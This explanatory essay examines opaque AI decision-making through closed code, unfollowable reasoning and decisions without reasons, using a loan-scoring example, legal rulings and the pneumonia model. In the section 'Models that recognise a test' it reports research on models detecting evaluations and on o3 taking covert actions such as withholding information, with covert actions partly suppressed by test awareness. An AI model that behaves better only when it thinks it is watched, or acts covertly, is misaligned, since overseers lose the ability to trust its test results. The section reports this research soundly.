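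Ratti argues that Humphreys focuses too narrowly on how the algorithm handles data. In his view, scientists can keep meaningful control over other important parts of a machine-learning system, so it would be wrong to conclude that they have lost control of their work. Likewise, the lender can still decide which facts about an applicant the network receives and what staff do with its score. But the applicant could not learn from either choice how the network used those facts.

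### The long sum and the short formula

The calculation is also enormous. A language model with 7 billion weights uses each weight roughly once for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 14 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 440 years for one token and 44,000 years for a reply of 100 tokens. At the same speed, she could apply the lender's short rule, which takes six operations, in six seconds.

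These figures make the calculation too long to check by hand, which is how some philosophers have defined opacity. But a calculation can be long without being hard to understand. Suppose the lender extended its rule to 10,000 facts about each applicant, each worth a fixed number of points. Scoring one person by hand would take more than five hours. The applicant would still know how much a late payment had lowered her score, because it would take off 10 points whatever the other 9,999 facts were. She could also sort the facts by how many points each had added or taken off to see which mattered most.

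A person can check every step of a calculation without understanding it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has confirmed that each is correct. She may still not grasp how the computations are connected, for instance that one variable rose because two others had risen a step earlier. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had come out differently. Following other philosophers, Beisbart treats these abilities as part of understanding why something happened.

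Søgaard, by contrast, thinks size is what makes a model inference-opaque. His test is to take a model that everyone finds easy to follow, add one suspected cause of opacity, and see whether the model becomes hard to follow. He tries this with size, continuous values, nonlinearity (roughly, effects that are not proportional to their causes), unlabelled internal quantities and step-by-step training, and finds that only size makes a model inference-opaque. For example, a simple word-counting model might rate a film review as positive because it contains eight favourable words and only four unfavourable ones. As reviews grow longer, there are eventually too many relevant words for anyone to hold in mind. He finds that a little nonlinearity does not make a model hard to follow, and shows that a chain of two threshold steps reduces to three simple formulas, for low, middling and high inputs. He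 tentatively suggests that no small model is inference-opaque.

Søgaard and Beisbart disagree partly about what counts as following a calculation. Søgaard wants a person to be able to hold the relevant factors in mind, which rules out the 10,000-term sum. The sum passes Beisbart's test, because a person can still say what would happen if things were slightly different. Beisbart's standard is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

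Some very short calculations do badly by that standard. Stein and Raidl give the example of a formula that biologists have used to study population size, which replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Ten rounds give about 0.53 if *x* starts at 0.51, and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. A person can do the whole calculation in 30 operations and check each one, but the result for 0.51 gives her little idea of the result for 0.52. Beisbart makes a similar point with the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules decide which squares on a grid live or die. The rules are easy to learn, but people find it very difficult to understand how a particular outcome arises.

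Neither example is a trained network, so they don't refute Søgaard's conjecture outright. But they suggest that reasoning is hard to follow because of how its steps depend on one another. If so, size matters mainly because a large network can contain a vast number of such dependencies, while the long sum has none.

### Are human brains any easier to follow?

A common objection is that the alternative to a neural network is often a person, and nobody can follow a brain's reasoning either. Søgaard argues that brains are more opaque than neural networks. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She makes the same diagnosis for a new patient, Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows. Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her and complains to the health board.

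The board would have trouble finding out. Mary may be unaware of her bias, and psychologists and philosophers have gathered ample evidence that people's reports of their own motives can be unreliable. Brain scanners cannot recover the exact computation in her brain, and she may have forgotten the patients who gave her the habit. An engineer could print out every step of a network's calculation and could in principle have kept its full training history. The engineer could also delete the eyebrows from Eric's photograph and run the network again, but nobody can repeat Mary's first meeting with Eric.

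Defenders of the view can reply that people normally ask each other for reasons rather than inspect brains. Zednik notes that we can legitimately explain human behaviour by neurobiology, by computation or by beliefs and desires, and explanations by beliefs and desires don't require a brain scan. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of two late payments, the applicant can ask what she would have decided if there had been only one. Her manager can check whether she approved other applicants who had three. If she did, she has to give a further reason or change her practice, and she may lose her job if she lied.

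Søgaard's evidence about introspection weakens this reply, because an officer may sincerely give a reason that did not move her. The reason still matters somewhat, because others can hold her to it in the next case. A lender could likewise publish its grounds for refusal and reverse any of its network's decisions that did not fit them. That would make the lender answerable for its decisions, though the network would be no easier to follow. Language models can also produce reasons on request, but those reasons may not match what produced the output.

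The comparison with brains also matters less where a simpler method would work. Søgaard says that opacity matters in practice only if there is a transparent alternative, and for a diagnosis the alternative may well be Mary. The lender, however, could go back to a rule with four numbers in it. Whether it should depends partly on how much accuracy it would lose.

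## The view that the problem is decisions no one can explain

Suppose the lender goes back to its four-number rule and prints it on the application form. The applicant can see the whole rule and check every step, so she has no complaint about closed access or opaque reasoning. She may still ask why the lender refused her, perhaps because she wants to know why a late payment should lose her 10 points or what she could do to get a loan next year. On this view, the lender owes her a reason for its decision, and neither source code nor a scientific theory of neural networks would give her one.

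The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses a case from Washington, D.C., in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary scoring model meant to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Publishing the code would have ended the secrecy, but each teacher would still have had to work out what in her work that year had led to her dismissal, and whether it should have.

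### Three questions in one

A loan applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" could be asking at least three things: what caused the output, what would have changed it, or what justifies the lender in using the rule that produced it.

For the loan applicant, the causal answer is the arithmetic that left her at 16 points when she needed 30. An answer about change might be that she would have scored 36 if she had made no late payments. A justifying answer would give reasons for counting late payments at all, for deducting 10 points rather than 5, and for setting the pass mark at 30.

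According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), a person affected by a decision is more likely to ask whether the decision maker is treating her fairly, or what she could do differently next time, than to ask what caused the decision.

A true cause of a decision may also be useless as advice. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment, whatever their score, and the applicant has one. Her score was also low enough for a refusal, so if she paid off the judgment and changed nothing else, the lender would refuse her again. Conversely, someone can know what would change a decision without knowing what produces it. The consumer group in the earlier example found the lender's cut-offs by trial and error, without seeing the rule.

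Neither kind of answer justifies the decision. If the lender took off 20 points for maternity leave, it could tell a refused mother exactly what had lowered her score and what would have raised it, and that explanation would strengthen her case against the lender. A justification, in turn, may not answer the other two questions. The lender might prove that its rule predicts defaults well and treats men and women alike without telling the applicant which of her circumstances had counted against her.

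### Clear rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people who call for explanations often treat two problems as one. Some rules are "inscrutable", their word for opaque reasoning. Others are "nonintuitive", meaning that anyone can see what the rule is but nobody can give a sensible explanation of why it should hold.

One of their examples comes from a study which found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. Suppose the lender finds a similar pattern in loan repayments and adds 14 points for anyone who has installed a browser. The applicant can see what caused her score, and that installing a browser would have raised it from 16 to 30. But she has no idea what browsers have to do with repaying a loan, and the lender may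 not either.

An analyst at the company in the browser study suggested that installing a browser shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. Selbst and Barocas distrust such stories because people produce them so easily. They discuss a well-known network that distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the photograph. The usual explanation is that wolves live in snowier places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas had conflicting memories of which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the opposite explanation would have sounded just as good.

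Intuition catches some mistakes. Researchers found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned to treat asthma as a sign of *lower* risk. The pattern in the hospital records was real, but it existed because asthmatic patients came to hospital sooner and were treated faster. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that sending them home would be dangerous. Selbst and Barocas then consider what would follow if the same model had linked survival to skin cancer. A doctor would have no reason to trust the link, but no good reason to dismiss it. Many of the patterns that make machine learning worth using are just as hard to judge, because people would not have thought of them.

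One response is to keep a strange rule unless an expert can see that it is wrong. Some legal scholars prefer the opposite default, at least when the rule disadvantages a protected group: a decision maker may use only factors with an intelligible connection to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas think that both defaults rely too much on intuition. They add that insisting on causes instead of correlations doesn't help, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

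### The argument for a right to reasons

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan how to meet those rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards. She thinks this matters most in institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Courts and welfare offices are examples, and the credit system often is too.

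Someone who wants to influence or challenge a rule needs to know what it is and the main reasons for it, while someone who wants to plan needs to know what she can do to meet it. For planning, Vredenburgh means general knowledge about the world, such as what tends to help people repay their loans, and not the history of one run of a program.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough, and would burden decision makers less than explanations would. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a number of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test used in the applications. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants with the same evidence would not have known that there was anything to complain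 about, because they would not have known why employers thought the test was relevant or whether it was.

A description of the general method can explain a decision without a detailed account of the individual case. The Australian government tried to detect overpaid welfare benefits with a program that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without a record of how the program had handled their own file.

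Vredenburgh therefore asks decision makers for a high-level description of their rules and for free experts who can help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. This keeps the cost down, and she accepts that the description may be only approximately true of a complex model. That is a serious concession, because the approximation may fail in exactly the case someone wants to dispute. For high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or concern something people are entitled to, she would forbid systems that give people no opportunity to learn how to satisfy the rules.

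*No right to an explanation*, an article in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research, argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right, even when the explanation is of a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh grants that an explanation achieves little where there is no way to appeal, and that making a scarce good less scarce is sometimes the better remedy. If the applicant could try ten lenders with ten different rules, any one lender's reasons would matter less to her. But this helps her only if the lenders do use different rules, and many may buy their scores from the same company.

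### What would have changed the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose giving people counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. The lender does not reveal the model's weights, and the applicant does not need to know how the model works.

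To find such a statement, the computer keeps the model's weights fixed, instead of adjusting them as in training, and changes a copy of the applicant's details until the output reaches the target. The search penalizes changes that move far from the details she gave. Repeating it from different starting points can produce several answers.

With the loan rule, the applicant can find them by hand:

| If this had been different | Her score | What she could do about it |
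|---|---|---|
| No late payments instead of 2 | 36 | Wait for them to drop off her record |
| A debt ratio of 12% instead of 40% | 30 | Pay off 70% of her debts, if her income stays the same |
| 10 years in the job instead of 3 | 30 | Stay for another seven years |

Any one of these differences would have secured the loan. All three statements are true, but each would lead her to do something different, even though the rule is public and has only four numbers. Combinations would also have worked, such as one late payment and five years in the job. A lender that may choose which statement to send has some power over what she does next. If it also sold debt-consolidation loans, it would have a motive to mention only her debts.

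Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the closest alternative, the one that changes her details least. To compare years with late payments and percentages, they divide each change by a measure of how much applicants typically differ on that feature (the median absolute deviation, which is the median of applicants' distances from the median) and add up the results. Suppose this typical difference is 7 years in the job, 1 late payment and 14 percentage points of debt ratio. Seven more years then count as a distance of 1, and the other two changes in the table as 2 each, so the closest alternative is to stay in the job. At another lender, with the same rule but different customers, the typical differences might be 2 years, 1 late payment and 28 percentage points. The distances are then 3.5, 2 and 1, so the same applicant would be advised to pay off debt instead.

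Wachter and colleagues recognise that no single measure of distance suits every case. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and taking account of what a person can change.

Following the advice can also go wrong, because a counterfactual explanation holds everything else constant, while in practice changing one thing can change others. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job that brings her debt ratio down to 12%. Her years in the job drop from 3 to 0, she scores 24, and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues leave out such connections on purpose, since an accurate causal model of people's lives would be very hard to build and explain. They also point out that counterfactuals help people find errors in their data. If the applicant's debt ratio is really 4% and a clerk typed 40, she will discover the mistake from the letter about her debts. With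 the correct figure, she scores 34 and should have had the loan.

The method can also expose discrimination, though not in every explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. For both black students, the changes included their race, from black to white. For the three white students, only the exam score changed, so none of them could have learned from their explanation that the network used race.

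Selbst and Barocas argue that counterfactuals are useful mainly for planning. They note that Wachter and colleagues concede that a person who wants to contest a decision will probably need to know the logic behind it. They also object that the approach takes the rules as given and holds people responsible for the bad outcomes they suffer. An applicant who is told that she needs ten years in the job learns how to satisfy the lender, but not whether that requirement is reasonable.

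### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. Others disagreed, and the dispute was largely about a phrase in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

The question reached the EU's highest court through a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score,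 suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

CK went back to court, where an expert said she would need the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had produced under the same rule during the surrounding year. The Vienna court asked the EU judges whether the law required the company to disclose this much.

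In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse.

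A company does not meet this standard merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right. People are entitled to contest a decision made by a machine alone, and they cannot do so properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The judges added that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the ruling gives some support to the remedy Wachter and colleagues proposed, even though it went against their reading of the law.

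The loan rule may be short enough that the objection to complex formulas doesn't apply. But a lender could probably also comply by sending the applicant the three statements in the table, and she still wouldn't know why the penalty is 10 points. The judgment requires the lender to explain the principles it applied, but barely addresses whether those principles were good.

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information whenever it would endanger a business secret. The judges held that a country may not settle the matter in advance like this. The company must instead give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore no longer withhold the formula simply by calling it secret, though CK had no automatic right to see it.

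This right covers decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation takes *on the basis of* output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if an employee has the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so since the 2025 judgment it matters most to people refused credit by a loan officer who used a score.

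It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and most duties on high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, describes the postponed duties as those in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its original date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and Chapter III contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before December 2027.

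### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons. Because the duty is in the statute, only Congress can repeal it, though regulators can revise the detailed rules and guidance. Selbst and Barocas describe those rules as they stood in 2018. The lender had to name the principal reasons, and could not simply say that the applicant had failed to reach a qualifying score. A sample form listed 24 reasons to tick, and the official commentary advised that giving more than four was unlikely to help the applicant. The lender did not have to say how or why a factor had counted against them.

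The lender could tick "length of employment", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations" on the loan applicant's notice. All three would be accurate, but she would not learn that removing one late payment would leave her at 26 and still refused, or that the mark for her debt ratio was 12%. Soon after the Act passed, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a harder case, in which an applicant scored on eight factors falls one point short. The lender could truthfully give all eight as principal reasons, since an improvement in any of them would have been enough.

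Taylor also found a lender with a real scoring system that simple reasons could not explain. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had stayed a little longer received 30, and those who had stayed between a year and a half and about three and a half years received 27. Applicants did not receive 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A notice that gave "length of residence" as the reason would be true, but an applicant might well conclude that she should stay put, and it would take several years for that to restore the points she had lost.

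Congress hoped that the notices would discourage discrimination as well as educate borrowers. Selbst and Barocas think the notices deter little discrimination beyond the most blatant cases. Each applicant sees only her own result, so she cannot tell whether the lender refuses women or black applicants more often. A lender that uses a factor closely associated with race can also honestly name that factor as its reason.

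Selbst and Barocas would judge whether a rule is justified by looking at how people made it. They want developers to record the choices behind a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The lender's file might show that the lender based the 10-point penalty on the records of past borrowers, and how many more loans went bad when it tested a rule without the penalty. A regulator could use such a file to judge whether the lender had taken reasonable care, even over a factor as odd as the choice of browser. Much of the file would probably be evidence that the rule predicts defaults accurately. Selbst and Barocas give accuracy some weight but don't think it is enough, because refusals under an accurate model can still fall mainly on already disadvantaged groups.

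## The view that reliability matters more than understanding

Other writers think that, for many purposes, people should ask for well-tested accuracy. On their view, closed access, opaque reasoning and unexplainable decisions are worth fixing only when they make a system less reliable or stop people from checking its reliability. The lender's network has to be right often enough in the conditions where the lender uses it, whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning.

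Biologists already rely in this way on AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced more than 200 million predictions, and Beisbart reports that a high fraction have proved highly accurate when compared with data. He thinks this record justifies believing that the next prediction will be true or very nearly true.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

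The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will hold because their theories cover almost everything that affects it. Medicine has far fewer theories that are this complete.

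Plausible medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

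London concludes that if a hospital prefers a less accurate model because people can follow it, the hospital is accepting missed diagnoses and needs to show what patients gain in return. But he doesn't think a high test score is enough, and he wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has been tested for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on data from varied settings and compare it in trials with the care patients would otherwise receive, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

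Few of the models whose accuracy people cite have met that standard. Researchers often test a model on records held back from the collection they trained it on, which is much weaker evidence than a randomised drug trial. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters in medicine when it hinders efforts to ensure that a model works on new patients, or makes it harder for doctors and models to make good decisions together. A doctor who can't tell when to overrule a model might do worse with it than with a slightly less accurate one that she can follow.

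### Testing for the aim itself

The philosopher Maya Krishnan extended the argument beyond medicine in 2020. She objects that nobody has properly defined "interpretability", and that people want it mainly to find out whether to believe a model's outputs, whether the model discriminates, and whether it will fail when conditions change. She argues that developers and auditors can pursue these aims directly by testing for accuracy, bias and robustness.

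The lender could compare its network's predictions with borrowers' repayment records. It could measure approval and error rates for men and women, and resubmit applications with only the applicant's sex changed. To test robustness, it could reword an application without changing the facts and see whether the decision stays the same.

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues partly support Krishnan, because seeing a model's internals barely improved estimates of the gap between two groups. But tests for such gaps find only what somebody thought to look for. The lender might compare men with women and never think to compare people who had taken parental leave with people who hadn't.

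### What a record of reliability consists of

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give this view a basis in the theory of knowledge. They accept that nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, but argue that scientists may still believe its results if the simulation is a reliable process, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

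They call their position computational reliabilism and list four sources of evidence, which would apply to the lender roughly as follows:

| Source of evidence | What the lender could do |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program calculates what its designers specified, then compare its predictions with actual repayments |
| Robustness analysis | Build several quite different models and see whether they agree |
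| History of successes and failures | Examine how similar models and methods have performed elsewhere |
| Expert knowledge | Ask experienced loan officers to judge the results |

Durán and Formanek consider expert judgment fairly weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger. They also require reasons to think that the checking methods are reliable, but admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

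In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medical AI. They doubt that using a second program to explain the first would remove the need for evidence of reliability, since doctors would also need grounds for trusting the explanation. However, they accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

Doboszewski and Elder set a stricter condition. They study the imaging of black holes, where astronomers combine sparse readings from radio telescopes around the world. Many images would fit the same readings, and nobody can check directly which is right. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can use machine learning even here, but should trust it only where other methods independently check the results. They also warn that a network trained on simulations can inherit the simulations' errors.

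### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters and copy the three figures for the loan rule. The lender wants to be confident that the model makes a mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 letters. Clerks check a random sample and find no mistakes.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the model would have a 0.9999 chance of reading any one letter correctly. Its chance of reading *n* letters without a mistake would be:

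Chance of no failures = 0.9999ⁿ

A model that fails on average once in 10,000 letters has about a 37% chance of processing 10,000 letters without a failure, so a perfect record of that length would be weak evidence that the model meets the target. For 30,000 letters, the chance is just under 5%, and it is lower still for a worse model. After a perfect record of that length, the lender could therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

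The number of failure-free trials needed at this level of confidence is about 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials. If one trial fails, the lender would need more than 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

This arithmetic works only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Suppose 1% of the letters come from self-employed people, whose finances are harder to describe. The sample of 30,000 then contains only about 300 of their letters, and a perfect record on those rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. If the lender starts advertising to self-employed people, its figure of 1 in 10,000 no longer applies to its customers.

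A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. A face-recognition system might identify the right suspect almost every time, but a single mistake could still send an innocent person to prison. Humphreys called such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and treated them as a central problem for theories that base trust on reliability.

### The pneumonia model

The asthma case mentioned earlier is difficult for this view, because the model did well on its tests but would still have endangered patients. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the case.

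Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors much as the loan rule does. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

A different program, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The researchers reasoned that the network must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could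 correct this by changing one weight.

Later work supported their caution. Caruana and colleagues trained a new model that graphs the effect of each factor separately. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing. The new model appeared to be about as accurate as a neural network, so hospitals might not have had to give up accuracy for a model they could read.

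Good test results failed to reveal the danger because every patient in the test, like every patient in the training data, had been treated in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They trained their models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The asthmatic patients in the test had therefore benefited from the same practice as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as low risk scored well.

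Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk would look accurate when tested on inpatients, but a hospital that relied on it would send home people who face a 20% risk there. Testing the model on ten times as many inpatients would only confirm the 5% figure more precisely.

London answers that the model correctly predicted who would die *under standard care*. A hospital could use it to find patients who needed more than the usual treatment. Deciding who could safely go home was a different task, for which nobody had validated the model. Cooper and colleagues had written that such predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials. A defender of reliability can add that nobody had to examine the network's internal workings to see this gap. The database contained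 no patients treated at home, so no test on it could show that home treatment was safe.

This is a good answer to the claim that reliability testing failed, since nobody had done the right test. But that test would have been hard to run. Researchers would have had to send some patients home to find out whether they died, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better data. Knowing that the database lacked home patients also wouldn't have told anyone which patients were in danger. A doctor who read the rule about asthma could see at once that patients with asthma were, before anyone was hurt. In this case, reading the model helped researchers find out what they needed to test.

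The lender has a similar gap in its evidence, because it finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its approved loans could have an excellent repayment record even if it had refused thousands of people who would have repaid, and it couldn't discover this from its own files.

### Models that recognise a test

A further difficulty is that some recent language models can tell that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork, and human judges scored 0.92. The researchers asked the question outright, so the result doesn't show how often a model considers it unprompted or acts on the answer.

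In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

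These were 2025 models in artificial situations, and the size of the effect may differ in newer models. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 trials without a failure show only how it behaves in tests it can recognise. More trials of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

One reply is to build tests from real tasks so that models find them harder to recognise as tests. Another is to count failures in actual use, as regulators do with the side effects of approved drugs, but that works only for failures that people notice and can tolerate a few times. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Such interventions can make testing more informative, but they require some of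 the understanding that people who rely on testing alone had hoped to do without.

### Aims that reliability does not serve

Durán and Jongsma concede that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result without justifying her in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may be putting the baby's safety first. An algorithm may also rank treatments by how long patients live, while a patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can discuss these choices with patients without being able to explain the algorithm. That seems right for treatment, where the patient can refuse what the algorithm recommends.

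The loan applicant has no such choice. Even if the lender could prove that 99% of its refusals were correct, she would not know whether hers was among the other 1%. To contest the refusal, she would need to know which facts counted against her. If a clerk had mistyped her debt ratio, she could not discover the error from the lender's overall record, nor could she learn from it what to change before applying again.

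She might also reject the lender's standard for success. A rule that deducted points for maternity leave might predict missed payments very accurately, but more evidence of that accuracy would not answer her objection that the lender should not use the rule.

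## Are these three problems or one?

Closed access and opaque reasoning are independent problems, because either can occur without the other. The lender can hide a simple rule, or publish a network that nobody can understand. Whether unexplainable decisions are a third problem depends on what people want when they ask for a reason.

### Eight combinations

A system can be open or closed, people may or may not be able to follow it, and its owner may or may not have an adequate reason for what it produces. The table gives an example of each combination. For a closed system, the second column records whether people could follow it if the owner showed it to them. A reason is adequate here only if it justifies the output, so saying what caused the output is not enough.

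| Access | Can people follow it? | Is there an adequate reason? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | The lender's printed rule, with repayment records that support each penalty |
| Open | Yes | No | The same rule with an added penalty for certain postcodes, which nobody can defend |
| Open | No | Yes | A network with published weights that writes a mathematical proof anyone can check |
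| Open | No | No | A network with published weights that refuses a loan, with no evidence to support the refusal |
| Closed | Yes | Yes | The lender's rule and its supporting records, kept in a drawer |
| Closed | Yes | No | Australia's welfare-debt program before campaigners publicised its method |
| Closed | No | Yes | The proof-writing network, if its owner lets people use it only through a website |
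| Closed | No | No | A secret network that refuses a loan, again with no supporting evidence |

COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, is closed and apparently simple, but people still dispute whether anyone can justify using it in sentencing.

Every combination has an example, so the three problems are independent by this standard. That changes if an adequate reason must be a full account of what caused the output. Anyone who can follow a rule can give that account, so the two examples of a system that can be followed but lacks an adequate reason no longer count. Neither do the two proof-writing examples, because a proof shows that a theorem is true, not how the network found it. A decision is then unexplainable exactly when the reasoning is opaque, so only two problems remain.

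Many people want something in between, such as a statement of which fact made the difference to the decision. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can provide that for a network whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### Answers that anyone can check

An output can be justified even when the reasoning behind it is opaque. Suppose someone asks a neural network for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, and it returns 83 and 97. Finding them by trying each prime number in turn would take 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. That multiplication gives the user a conclusive reason to accept the answer, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at it.

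*Through A Glass, Darkly*, by the legal scholar Chesterman (2020), gives a less tidy example. The programmers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, could not explain how it came up with the strategies that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee said that in the first game AlphaGo made a move no human would have played, and it became clear only later that the move had prepared the way for its victory. People could then give a reason for the move in terms of the game, but they still could not say how the network had chosen it.

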